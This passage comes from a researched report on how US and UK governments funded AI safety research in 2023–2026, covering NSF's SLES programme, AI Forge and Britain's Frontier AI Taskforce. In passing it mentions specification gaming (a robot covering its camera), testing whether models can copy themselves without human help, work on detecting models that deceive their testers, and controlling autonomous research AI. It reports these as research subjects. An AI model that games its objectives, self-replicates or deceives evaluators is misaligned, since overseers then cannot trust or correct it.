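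Kyriakos Vamvoudakis of Georgia Tech leads the other project, or at least his university's share of it. He wants to combine methods that learn a model of how the world responds to actions with methods that learn good actions directly. Georgia Tech's *AE Professor's Research Aims to Improve Decision-Making in Artificial Intelligence* puts his grant at $400,000 and lists control theory and formal methods among his tools.

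His abstract also uses the call's wording to introduce a project in control engineering, his own field. CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches* opens with systems that are "rapidly increasing in size, acquiring new capabilities", and then criticizes "pointwise" evaluation. NSF's call shared this language with the 2021 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues. Applicants naturally repeat a funder's phrases, so an abstract is poor evidence of what first interested a researcher in the subject.

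Both known projects from the round belong to the same engineering tradition as most of the first eleven, but two records are too few to describe the whole round. The workshop's list of participants does not identify the other grant-holders, because it mixes them with invited outsiders.

### Did the money reach the right researchers?

SLES can be criticised for attracting few people who worked on the alignment of large language models. NSF had warned about systems that competently pursue unintended objectives and had invited research on the internal logic of learned models, but it gave most of the first grants to researchers who studied vehicles, robots and other controlled machines. *Science of Safe AI*, the 2025 workshop report, found that most investigators came from control theory, cyber-physical systems or formal methods. The workshop's organisers evidently thought this too narrow, since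 one purpose of the meeting, according to the ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*, was "to broaden the scope of SLES".

The design of the call probably contributed to this result. The required sections favored applicants with a measurable idea of safety, and the rule on adversaries excluded work on jailbreaks. Companies, which had much of the expertise on large models, were ineligible. Few academics may also have been ready to propose alignment research in early 2023. The public record does not show whether such researchers applied and were rejected or never applied.

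Defenders of the programme can reply that it brought researchers from established fields into a small one. NSF had set out to "create a community of researchers", and people who had spent their careers on aircraft, power grids and robots knew things that language-model researchers mostly did not, such as how to state the conditions under which a claim holds and how to build a monitor that intervenes before an accident. Safety work on language models relied heavily on testing and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), which can reveal failures but cannot show that none remain.

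The reply is convincing on the broadening of the field, but weaker on guarantees. According to *Science of Safe AI*, formal verification can give worst-case guarantees for some neural networks, such as a well-known family designed to prevent mid-air collisions between drones and other aircraft. But verification scales badly to large networks and often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning. Local robustness, a common guarantee, establishes that a network's output stays the same when its input changes very slightly, but not that the output was right. Probabilistic guarantees are more practical for complex systems, but they depend on assumptions about the inputs that may fail once the system is in use.

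For language models in particular, the participants thought strong formal bounds "difficult to achieve". The SLES investigators therefore brought a standard of evidence that alignment research needed, but had no method for meeting it on the largest models. Several of the grants were still running in 2026, so it is too early to rule one out. On the evidence so far, the awards did not match the broadest worries in the call, as critics say, but were still a reasonable use of $20 million, as defenders say.

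### The workshop's new agenda

The February 2025 workshop was also the programme's annual meeting for investigators. Its organisers also invited specialists in machine-learning theory and language processing. The participants divided into four groups, which discussed how to define safety, design for it, analyse it, and deal with attacks.

The participants could not agree on a single definition of safety. *Science of Safe AI* distinguishes safety as a property of a system's state (a drone does not hit the ceiling), as resistance to adversaries, and as a relationship with the people who use the system. On the third view, a model that reaches the right answer for the wrong reasons is unsafe. The participants agreed that safety depends on context. A robot spilling water does little harm in a laboratory but could be serious in the home of someone who needs assistance.

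They also raised a problem with NSF's advice to assume "appropriately pessimistic" conditions. If engineers exaggerate the worst case, a system may become so cautious that it is less safe, like a car that brakes hard at every shadow.

The largest change from the original call was the inclusion of adversaries, which NSF had mostly ruled out two years earlier. Participants discussed jailbreaks, poisoned training data and the theft of private information from models. They thought researchers had paid too little attention to attacks on robots and on AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. They also asked how groups of agents might resist a rogue member, and whether systems that reason at length are easier or harder to attack.

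The report proposes a research programme that would bring together specialists in human-AI interaction, machine-learning theory, foundation models and formal methods. It argues that industry gives safety a lower priority because the benefits are hard to turn into revenue, so safety research is a good use of government money. The participants would probably have received some of that money, so they had an interest in recommending it. The economic argument is still reasonable, at least for safety work that mainly benefits people other than a company's customers.

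### What replaced the programme

NSF now lists SLES as archived, and the call set no deadline after January 2024. As of October 2026, NSF does not seem to have issued another solicitation with the same purpose. The nearest thing to a successor is AI Forge, which NSF and DARPA announced in 2026 with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that works with companies on testing AI.

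AI Forge covers interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its outputs), control (keeping a system within set limits) and robustness against attack. All three are familiar subjects in AI safety, but AI Forge's stated purpose is "breakthroughs in AI for national security". NSF and DARPA developed fifteen research challenges with AI companies and the chief AI officers of defence and intelligence agencies. They argue that companies neglect these problems because the work has no immediate commercial use. The workshop had made a similar argument about safety, though it did not single out military needs.

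The agencies began with a request for information, which asks universities what they could do and does not award grants. Responses were due on 22 June 2026. DARPA's *AI Forge* reports nearly 130 responses and traces the three subjects to America's AI Action Plan, the federal government's AI strategy. Research money comes later, through what NSF's *AI Forge* describes as a forum of companies, universities and government bodies, with a non-profit as administrator.

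In a letter reprinted in *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* (2026), DARPA's programme manager, Matthew Marge, estimated that projects would be worth between $750,000 and $3 million or more and last up to a year. The first cycle had a lower ceiling of $1.5 million per project, according to *About AI Forge*, a page by GovSignals, the company that runs the AI Forge website. The people who shared Marge's letter on LessWrong, an online forum popular with alignment researchers, called the work "a crucial step" towards getting alignment research into government and military use.

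The forum's rules for applicants differ from those of SLES. A university must first join the forum, and may then submit one five-page abstract per cycle, on a single challenge. Only American citizens and permanent residents may lead a project. A governing council chooses which teams will present at a "Pitch Day" and which of them will receive money. SLES did not limit the number of proposals from each university, and outside experts reviewed full proposals.

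In August 2026 the forum listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects, and GovSignals' *AI Forge* described the first cycle as closed. The organisers have added a fourth subject, assurance, for the second cycle. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists challenges that include checking the scientific work of AI systems that exceed human expertise, and controlling AI that does research on its own. These challenges are closer to what many alignment researchers worry about than most of the SLES awards were. The page gives 23 October as the date for the next schedule.

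Whether AI Forge counts as a dedicated call is debatable, but it is best seen as a defence programme on overlapping subjects, not a third round of SLES. It funds work that most people in the field would recognise as safety research, but the agencies justify it by national security and faster adoption of AI, and they send the solicitation to members of the forum. It also involves NSF's directorate for technology and partnerships, whereas SLES belonged to computer science.

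## What ChatGPT changed in the agencies

By the end of November 2022, NSF had probably been discussing SLES with outsiders for most of a year, so ChatGPT cannot have started those talks. It could still have affected what the agency did next. When a subject suddenly fills the news, legislators and ministers ask agencies what they are doing about it. Senior officials may approve a draft in days instead of weeks. Press officers describe existing work as an answer to the new concern, and researchers who had never considered the subject decide to apply for grants. Political pressure and faster approval could explain why a funder issued a call, but they leave less evidence than the publicity and new applicants, which come too late to explain it.

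### ChatGPT as a focusing event

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for something that suddenly draws attention to a problem officials had been neglecting. John Kingdon, who introduced the idea, included disasters, powerful symbols and policymakers' personal experiences. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) examined natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most focusing events changed which issues dominated their area of policy. They could also prompt interest groups to organise, and these groups often tried to widen or contain the debate.

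Birkland (2018) later argued that Kingdon's original idea was too broad. Mowl (2005), in *Disaster Politics and Agenda Setting*, summarises a stricter definition. The event must be rare and sudden, and must cause harm or reveal a danger of future harm. The harm must fall mainly on one place or community, and the public and policymakers must learn of the event at the same time. A large oil spill meets all these conditions. ChatGPT's release was sudden, and officials learned of it when the public did, but it caused no obvious damage, and the feared harms had no particular location.

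*Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) treats ChatGPT's release as a focusing event, because a successful product launch can show what a technology might do, much as an accident shows how it might fail. The study covers 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT, posted by 1.6 million users in 117 countries in the nine weeks after the release. People with programming or mathematical skills tended to join the discussion early and approve of ChatGPT, while people who wrote for a living tended to join later and were more sceptical. The discussion became more critical mainly because these later users joined, rather than because early enthusiasts changed their minds.

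The launch of ChatGPT gave officials less direction about what to fund than a disaster often does. An oil spill, for example, leads them to look at tanker safety. Faster computers, new school courses, a national rival to OpenAI and safety research were all equally reasonable things to fund after ChatGPT. Even if ChatGPT made governments want to spend money on AI, something else had to direct that money to safety.

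### How far political attention rose

The best before-and-after evidence about officials comes from American local government. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) put the same questions to 524 elected officials in spring 2022 and to 504 in May and June 2023. The share who wanted the government to regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%, with a larger increase among Republicans (43% to 68%) than among Democrats (75% to 84%). The share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%.

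With samples of this size, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about six percentage points, so the 18-point rise in support for regulation is very probably real. The rise is harder to attribute to ChatGPT, because GPT-4, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing chatbot all came out between the two surveys, and the Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement while the 2023 survey was in progress. Hatz and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out other influences. They also focused more on what officials wanted than on how much attention officials paid to AI, and 57% of the officials thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years.

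Counts of bills and speeches come closer to measuring attention. Members of Congress proposed 88 bills related to AI in 2022 and 181 in 2023, according to Hatz and colleagues. State legislators introduced 191 in 2023, an increase of 440%, which implies about 35 the year before. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) cites a wider count from the AI Index, an annual survey of the field, in which mentions of AI in legislative proceedings across 49 countries rose 74%, from 1,247 in 2022 to 2,175 in 2023.

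Some of this growth might have happened without ChatGPT. Mentions of AI in Congress and the British Parliament were already rising in 2020, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), though they fell in Canada. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of 33 parliaments, found that speeches about AI still made up only 1.06% of substantive debate in 2023 and 1.70% in 2026.

Greater attention to AI did not always change politicians' views or make them lead the debate. *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the German research centre CAIS (not the Center for AI Safety), reports that Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer studied parliamentary documents from 2020 to 2024 and found that the narratives about AI hardly changed after ChatGPT. In Sweden, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues studied newspaper opinion pieces from the early 2010s onwards for *Setting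 the AI Agenda* (2024), and found in preliminary results that academics led the debate while politicians stayed fairly quiet. American senators were more active, and one subcommittee held six hearings on the "Oversight of AI" in 2023 and 2024. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines those hearings for signs of industry influence.

These measures show that political interest in AI grew after ChatGPT, but they are too coarse to explain a decision at NSF in early 2023. They compare whole years, or surveys about a year apart, while the SLES call appeared 89 days after ChatGPT's release. That was only two months into 2023, so most of that year's bills and speeches probably came later.

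### Michael Littman's account

In July 2022, Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, began a three-year term as head of NSF's Division of Information and Intelligent Systems, the agency's main unit for AI research. When NSF approached him earlier that year, he thought he had missed the exciting part. According to Baek, in *Brown Alumni Magazine Interviews Michael Littman About His New Role*, he regarded 2016 as AI's great year because DeepMind's AlphaGo program had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol. He later said, "AI had not finished having its moment when I got here".

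So Littman, the new head of NSF's AI division, did not expect a surge of public interest, and any plans for a safety programme that summer are unlikely to have relied on one. He did know the arguments about AI risk. Soon after he arrived, he decorated his bare office with a picture of a globe made of paper clips, generated with DALL-E. It was a joking reference to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of an AI that is told to make paper clips and converts the whole planet into them. The story is an extreme case of a system competently achieving an objective nobody intended, a worry NSF would include in the SLES call. The picture suggests the idea was familiar at NSF, but it isn't evidence that anyone there was planning to fund work on it.

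On his first day, colleagues told Littman that he would co-chair the federal working group on AI research and write the national plan for that research. His reaction was "What? Now?" He took the job more than four months before ChatGPT came out.

After researchers had submitted their first SLES proposals, Littman told Federal News Network that NSF was trying to "respond to the moment" now that ChatGPT and other systems had brought AI into the mainstream. He was talking about NSF's AI work in general, and some of the programmes he went on to describe had been running for years. But the article opens with SLES, so a reader could take the remark to mean that ChatGPT prompted that programme. He explained SLES by comparing software with bridges and aeroplanes, and asked how a system could remain safe while it kept learning from new data.

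FedScoop's *Q&A* with Littman suggests that NSF was wary of responding too strongly to ChatGPT. A year of excitement about chatbots could easily have shifted a division's budget towards them, but Littman said the agency had taken care not to "just swing the spotlight at language models" and neglect other kinds of AI. It continued to support systems based on logic and explicit knowledge because he expected the best systems eventually to combine these with machine learning.

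Chatbots raised a confidentiality problem that few people at NSF would have needed to think about in early 2022. A reviewer who pastes an unpublished proposal into a commercial chatbot may disclose it to the company. According to FedScoop, NSF set up a group to consider whether its outside reviewers could use generative AI, and told reviewers to follow the existing confidentiality rules until it issued guidance.

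Littman is a good source on the mood at NSF in 2023 but a less reliable one on how SLES began. If Hendrycks's dates are right, the talks had been going on for about six months when Littman arrived. In these interviews he explains the programme's purpose but doesn't say who proposed it or when.

### The national research plan of May 2023

The plan that Littman inherited became the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023). The council coordinates science policy across the federal government, and the plan sets priorities for agencies but doesn't award money. The White House had asked for public comments on it in February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT. More than 60 researchers, organisations and individuals replied, and most raised either the safety and security of AI or its ethical, legal and social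 effects, so concern about safety was already common among the people who answer such requests.

The published plan kept all eight strategies from the 2019 edition, including one on ensuring "the safety and security of AI systems", and added one on international collaboration. Safety already had its own strategy before ChatGPT, so any effect ChatGPT had on the plan's treatment of safety must be in the details of the strategies.

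One passage under the strategy for basic research can be dated closely because it mentions GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March 2023, ten weeks before the plan came out. The plan called for research to reduce fabricated answers and harmful biases in large models, protect the models against attack, and explain their outputs. Elsewhere it called for a better theory of how generative AI works. Its safety strategy called for agencies to fund "Safety by Design", meaning safety work at every stage from design to monitoring after release, partly because more people without technical training were using AI models. That reason fits the months after ChatGPT's release well, though it would also have made sense a year earlier.

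The safety strategy also covers the worries most closely associated with AI safety as a separate field. It lists "existential risk" from artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that could match people across most kinds of thinking. It also lists specification gaming, in which a system meets a numerical target without doing the task, like a cleaning robot that covers its camera so that it sees no dirt. It concludes that such risks are hard to quantify and need more research. This passage may not be a response to the public alarm of spring 2023. The 2023 edition of the plan reuses text from 2016 and 2019, so the passage may be older than ChatGPT, and the plan came out a week before the extinction statement.

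The plan cannot have caused the SLES call either, because NSF published the call twelve weeks before the plan appeared on 23 May 2023 (NITRD, 2023). NSF officials also helped to write the plan, so similar ideas in the two documents may simply reflect the same people's views.

### The $140 million that predated ChatGPT

The clearest example of old work with a new presentation is the $140 million for seven National AI Research Institutes. NSF announced the money as part of a wider federal effort to deal with "AI-related opportunities and risks". The White House published a fact sheet on responsible AI on the same day, 4 May 2023. *Latest AI announcements from the US government include updated strategic plan* (Smith, 2023) lists the fact sheet. Someone following the news that spring could reasonably have concluded that ChatGPT had alarmed the government and that the money was new funding in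 response.

NSF had opened the competition on 8 October 2021, almost fourteen months before ChatGPT's release. Preliminary proposals were due by 14 January 2022 and full proposals by 13 May 2022, more than six months before the chatbot came out.

| | Call of October 2021 | Announcement of May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $140 million expected | $140 million |
| Number of institutes | About seven | Seven |
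| Themes | Cybersecurity, AI and the brain, farming and forestry, decision making, trustworthy AI, education | The same six |
| Institutes for trustworthy AI | One | One, led by the University of Maryland |
| Main reason given | Economic growth and a better quality of life | Opportunities and risks of AI |

Only the last row of the table changed much. ChatGPT could not have influenced who applied or what they proposed. It might have changed which applicants NSF chose, but the awards match the 2021 plan in number, theme and total budget. NSF had already announced one of the seven in January 2023, an institute led by the University at Buffalo that screens young children for speech and language difficulties. ChatGPT may have affected the date of the announcement, the White House's involvement and the emphasis on risk.

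This emphasis was selective but not false. NSF had made trustworthy AI one of the original themes, and in 2021 its description of relevant research already included "AI safety, security, and privacy." But most of the institutes had other main purposes, and the $140 million as a whole was neither safety funding nor a response to ChatGPT.

The first NSF institutes competition that could have been a response to ChatGPT opened on 1 August 2023. The earliest deadline for preliminary proposals was 31 October, and NSF expected to make awards in the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years. Any institute created because of ChatGPT would therefore have begun work in 2024 at the earliest.

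### What ChatGPT could have changed in SLES

ChatGPT's influence is harder to judge for SLES than for the institutes, because NSF published the SLES call after ChatGPT's release. The talks that led to the call and much of its wording probably predate the release, so ChatGPT does not explain why NSF decided to issue it.

NSF could still have issued the call sooner because of ChatGPT. An official who saw the news in December 2022 might have sped up the release of a finished draft without changing its text. None of the public testimony describes this, and the national plan provides some evidence against it. The plan included GPT-4 within ten weeks of that model's release. NSF had almost thirteen weeks between ChatGPT's release and the SLES call, enough time to add a sentence about the chatbot if it wanted the call to look like a response. The comparison is imperfect, because a national plan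 surveys current technology while a solicitation mainly tells applicants the rules, but it makes the absence of ChatGPT from the call a little more informative. If NSF did hurry, it probably brought the date forward by weeks rather than years.

The first round went only slightly over budget, so there is little sign that NSF enlarged the programme as public interest grew. The agency spent over $800 million on AI in the 2023 fiscal year and funded about 500 new projects, according to GovCIO Media's *NSF Funded 500 New AI Programs in 2023 With More to Come*. The first SLES awards were equivalent to a little over 1% of that amount.

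ChatGPT had more opportunity to influence the applications. Some researchers may have applied because the subject had become fashionable, and others may have added language models to projects they already had in mind. Littman told Federal News Network that NSF had received "some really fantastic proposals", and the agency funded two more projects than it had planned. This is consistent with strong applications, but NSF does not seem to have published how many it received, so outsiders can't tell whether the number was unusually large. Few of the winning projects were about generative AI, so any effect on their subjects was small. ChatGPT had been available for over a year by the second deadline, in January 2024, but applicants were still answering a call from February 2023.

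ChatGPT's effect on publicity is much easier to see. NSF added generative AI to the programme's stated aims in the award notice, which it published one day after President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety. The date looks political, although it also fell within the usual six months for decisions. In the notice, NSF's director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, said the agency considered safety "paramount to the responsible expansion and evolution of AI".

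By the end of the year, the description of SLES had moved further from the original text. Bates's review of NSF's year, *2023*, used SLES as an example of investment in "AI security" and mentioned the executive order two sentences later. The call had excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, which is what most specialists mean by "AI security." The president's order covered both safety and security, so "security" was a convenient word that December, but it poorly described what NSF had decided to fund in February.

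ChatGPT had more room to affect decisions in Britain, where ministers did not mention an AI taskforce until March 2023.

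## Expert statements on extinction risk and the British £100 million

British ministers set the taskforce's £100 million budget before most of the expert warnings of 2023 appeared, and changed its purpose afterwards. The taskforce is therefore the best case for studying whether those warnings affected public spending.

### Four warnings and their requests

In late March, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the companies refused, the signatories wanted governments to impose the pause. More than 1,000 researchers and technologists signed, including Elon Musk, according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. They described an "out-of-control race" to build systems that even their creators could not reliably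 control. They also called for longer-term measures, including new regulators, audits, legal liability and public funding for technical safety research, but did not specify an amount.

At the start of May, Geoffrey Hinton announced that he had left Google to talk more openly about the dangers of AI. He told a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI systems would learn how to manipulate people from everything people had written, and that he was "not sure there is a solution". His departure drew attention to the danger but came with no specific request to governments.

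The CAIS statement of 30 May was a single 22-word sentence that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". According to its preamble, as reported in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the statement was meant to open up discussion. Its brevity probably helped attract signatures, because people could sign without agreeing on a remedy.

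Hayward (2023) reports in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* that more than 350 scientists and industry leaders signed the statement. The signatories listed by the Center for AI Safety included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI. Meta's leaders did not sign. In the press release, Hendrycks called for guardrails, new institutions and global action, but did not ask for research money.

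The last of the four warnings, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, appeared on 24 October, a week before the Bletchley summit. In it, Yoshua Bengio, Hinton and more than twenty co-authors asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. It was the only warning that gave a figure for research funding. A third of NSF's AI spending in the 2023 fiscal year would have been about $270 million, compared with $20 million over two years for SLES. The real gap was smaller, because some of NSF's other AI projects also dealt with safety and ethics.

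### What the dates rule out

None of these warnings can have triggered SLES, because NSF published the call before all four. The first deadline for proposals, 26 May, fell four days before the CAIS statement, so the statement couldn't have persuaded anyone to apply in the first round or changed what they proposed.

The open letter and Hinton's departure came while researchers were still writing their proposals, and may have encouraged a few of them. NSF's reviewers assessed the proposals after the CAIS statement had been in the news, but most awards still went to projects on robots, vehicles and control. Only applicants in the second round, which closed in January 2024, could have read all four warnings before applying.

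The warnings had more opportunity to influence the British funding. Ministers first mentioned the taskforce on 13 March, in a review of foreign and security policy, before the open letter appeared. They announced the £100 million on 24 April, about a month after the letter but a week before Hinton's news and five weeks before the CAIS statement. So only the letter, of the four, could have influenced the size of the budget, and nothing in the April announcement suggests that it did. The later warnings could still have changed what the money was for.

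### The taskforce in April

The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* presented the taskforce mainly as a way to make Britain richer and more self-reliant. Ministers wanted "sovereign" capabilities, meaning AI that Britain could build and run without depending on foreign suppliers, and wanted public services to use it. They expected the first pilots within six months. They cited estimates that this kind of AI could raise global GDP by 7% over a decade and triple national productivity growth. On the day of the announcement, the law firm Akin Gump (2023) wrote that the money would go towards models meant to rival ChatGPT.

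Ministers did say they wanted Britain to be a "global standard bearer for AI safety". Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, said the taskforce would prioritise the safety and reliability of AI systems so that the public and businesses would trust the technology enough to adopt it. A hospital, for instance, won't buy software that reads scans unless the doctors there trust the results. Safety in this sense is partly a condition for selling and using AI, and is compatible with wanting as much AI as possible as soon as possible.

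### How the remit changed

Ministers were describing the taskforce quite differently by 18 June, when they appointed Ian Hogarth as its chair. Hogarth was a technology investor who had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. In April, shortly before the £100 million announcement, he had published an essay in the *Financial Times* urging companies to slow the race towards what he called God-like AI.

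The phrase "AI safety" appears once in the April announcement and nine times in the UK government's June announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, including three references to the coming summit. The June announcement does not mention sovereign capabilities or procurement. It makes safety research "a key focus" for the months before the summit. According to the announcement, AI companies had promised the taskforce early or priority access to their models. Hogarth said the field of AI safety had been "under-resourced even as AI capabilities have accelerated".

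In September, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced its new name in its first progress report and described its mission as building a research team to "evaluate risk at the frontier of AI". Hogarth said, for example, that a model that writes software as well as a person could help someone launch cyberattacks, and that a model that is good at biology could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. He argued that a neutral body had to test for such abilities, because companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework".

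The taskforce at first kept its older aims alongside its new mission. Twelve days after the renaming, the government told Parliament that the taskforce would also strengthen British AI capability and develop public-sector uses for frontier models, according to UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023). Ministers separated the two kinds of work only in November, when they turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute.

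| Date in 2023 | Safety work | National capability and adoption |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | A priority, mainly to build trust in AI | The main purpose, with money for infrastructure and procurement |
| 18 June | "A key focus" before the summit | Still an aim, with few details |
| 7 September | The stated mission: evaluating frontier risk | Almost absent from the progress report |
| 19 September | Evaluating risk and building a safety research team | Listed again as part of the team's work |
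| 2 November | Continues in the new institute | Stays in the technology department |

The taskforce was already three months old in June, and ministers had founded it mainly for a purpose other than safety. Officials later described it as if safety had been its purpose from the start. According to Parallel Parliament, which republishes parliamentary records, the department said in answer to a written question that the prime minister had launched the taskforce in June to build a team that could evaluate frontier risk. Someone who read only that answer would conclude that the government had created the taskforce just after the CAIS statement and for a closely related reason.

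The UK government also changed how it described the money. In April, the £100 million was for infrastructure and procurement. In November, when the government introduced the institute, it cited this initial £100 million as proof that Britain was "providing more funding for AI safety than any other country in the world". The amount is therefore poor evidence of how much ministers were willing to spend on safety research in spring 2023. The November claim could still be true, because a government can change its plans for money it hasn't spent.

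### What the money bought

Hogarth told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 12 September that the money had gone "primarily on recruiting expert AI researchers into government", in evidence recorded in the committee's *Large language models* (2023). Baroness Harding remarked that £100 million would pay for quite a lot of them. He had ten after eleven weeks, and said some recruits could earn ten times as much in the private sector. When the committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, asked whether all the money would go on salaries, he replied that he was describing only the spending to date.

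The department reported 14 researchers in its written answer. If each had cost £200,000 a year, which is a guess and probably a generous one for the civil service, their salaries would have totalled £2.8 million, a small part of the budget. By the following spring, the AI Safety Institute (2024) had more than 30 technical researchers, still far fewer than £100 million a year could pay for.

The taskforce also worked with outside organisations, and had eleven partners by the end of October, according to Hogarth (2023). ARC Evals tested whether models could copy themselves and adapt without human help, and the security firm Trail of Bits studied how frontier AI might affect cyberattacks. Apollo Research, one of the newest partners, looks for signs that a model is deceiving the people who test it. The taskforce probably paid some of these partners, but the government does not seem to have published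 the amounts.

The taskforce invited other organisations to get in touch if they thought they could help. The invitation set no budget, rules or deadline for research proposals, so it was not a dedicated funding call. The government was also building a supercomputer in Bristol that safety researchers would be able to use, but most of the money for it came from a separate computing budget of about £900 million.

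There is no public figure for how much of the £100 million reached outside researchers. Ministers announced the first grants programme for them, worth £8.5 million, in May 2024. By the end of October 2023, NSF had already awarded universities $10.9 million from a much smaller programme. Britain had a larger budget labelled "safety", but the United States was ahead in paying academics to do the research.

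Hogarth had a reasonable case for hiring first. When he arrived in June, the department employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join in April. With only one such specialist, it would have struggled to write a good call for proposals or judge the responses. Hiring was also the quickest way to have something to show at a summit less than five months away, which was too soon for a grants competition to produce results.

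### How leaders reacted

Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, shared the CAIS statement on Twitter almost at once and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this". He told broadcasters that he wanted to reassure people worried by reports of an existential risk, and that Britain could play a "leadership role" by working with companies and other countries. He talked about guardrails and regulation but did not mention research funding.

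His government's policy had not yet changed. The day after the statement appeared, Hayward described the British approach to regulation as "keenly light touch". The March white paper had mentioned existential risk only in passing, as severe but unlikely, and had left the rules to existing regulators in each sector.

Sunak returned to the statement on 26 October, in his speech announcing the AI Safety Institute. According to *Sunak says AI safety must be 'global priority'*, he repeated the sentence and attributed it to leading experts. He also said he did not want to be alarmist and that this was not a risk people needed to be "losing sleep over right now". The UK government published a paper on frontier risks the same day and acknowledged that experts held a range of views.

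When a reporter asked about the statement, the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, called AI one of the most powerful technologies of the time and said the country had to mitigate its risks before it could seize the opportunities. She did not endorse the claim about extinction or promise any money. The newsletter *Extinction risk* invited readers to compare her answer with her response to a similar question in March, as a sign of how seriously governments now took the subject.

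### Did the statement change their minds?

In its review of the year, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) claimed that the statement had "significantly affected the thinking of top leaders in the US and UK". As evidence, it quoted Sunak's tweet and Jean-Pierre's answer, and noted that the president of the European Commission had read the whole sentence in her annual address. These responses show that leaders noticed the statement and found it useful to quote. They are weaker evidence of what those leaders thought beforehand, and CAIS had an obvious interest in claiming that the statement had influenced them.

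Some outside observers drew the same conclusion. A post on Inforrm, a blog about media law, said that claims of an existential threat "seem to have jolted" Sunak into action. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) places his June announcement of the summit amid panic among policymakers after the statement. Both accounts fit the order of events, but neither gives inside evidence of why he acted.

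The change seems to have begun earlier. In April, the Government Office for Science (2023), which advises ministers, started consulting experts for its paper on frontier AI. Donelan recruited Rajkumar the same month, and Hogarth later credited Rajkumar with influencing many of the government's efforts on frontier safety. Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, six days before they signed the CAIS statement. The government's account of that meeting listed "existential threats" among the risks discussed.

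Ministers also gave other reasons for acting. In her foreword to the paper that introduced the institute, Donelan called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity" and did not mention the CAIS statement. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, Donelan (2023) told Baroness Stowell that companies' own safety research had no common standard, and that only governments could run tests that involved national security. In a later hearing published by UK Parliament, Stowell suggested to the AI minister, Viscount Camrose, that policy had moved towards safety and risk "once the taskforce was established".

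No minister or official seems to have publicly confirmed or denied that the CAIS statement changed the taskforce's purpose. The statement probably made the change easier to defend, because Sunak could cite hundreds of experts who shared a concern that had sounded eccentric a few months earlier. It may also have brought the change forward by some weeks. But the private meetings, the new staff and the choice of Hogarth could plausibly have moved the taskforce in the same direction without it. Drafts of the taskforce's terms of reference from May and early June 2023 would be strong evidence of whether the statement changed its purpose.

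### One organisation in several events

CAIS had a part in the NSF programme, the extinction statement and the British summit, so the three were not independent signs that governments and experts had reached the same view. CAIS published the statement and, by its own account, helped to start SLES. It also described itself as "one of the primary technical advisors" working with the taskforce on the summit's science track.

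The British government confirmed part of this last claim. In September the taskforce named CAIS among its first partners, and Hogarth wrote that he would work with Hendrycks and his team before the summit to "interface with and enable the broader scientific community". This was a more modest role than the one CAIS had claimed. The taskforce's research team also included people who had worked at CAIS.

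Bengio signed the CAIS statement, joined the taskforce's advisory board and was the first-named author of the October paper. David Krueger, a Cambridge researcher, also co-wrote that paper and was helping the taskforce plan its research. Two of the paper's authors were therefore already advising one of the governments it addressed when it called for a third of public funders' AI budgets. The overlap is not sinister, because governments that want expert advice on a small field will naturally hear from the same few people. But agreement between an official text and an expert statement may show only that the same people contributed to both.

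There is no public evidence that CAIS had anything to do with the £100 million when ministers announced it in April. Its documented work for the taskforce began months later, and CAIS may then have affected how the British government used the money.

### Did extinction displace present harms?

Critics argued that talk of extinction diverted governments from damage that AI was already doing. Testing whether a chatbot can copy itself to another computer, for example, does not help a person rejected by a biased hiring tool. The AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies the power of technology companies, says existential concerns "took center stage" in 2023, often eclipsed the harms of corporate control over AI, and drew attention away from passing new laws and enforcing existing ones. It cites an article by the journalist Laurie Clarke about how "Silicon Valley doomers" were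 shaping Sunak's plans.

In February 2024, Baroness Stowell's committee made a related complaint that government policy was too focused on "a narrow view of AI safety", according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). The committee wanted more attention to near-term security and societal risks. But it also wanted ministers to do more to promote AI's opportunities, fearing that Britain would otherwise come to depend on foreign companies. According to ITPro's *The UK government’s AI goals are being stifled by ‘apocalyptic concerns’*, the committee was echoing "widespread existing unease".

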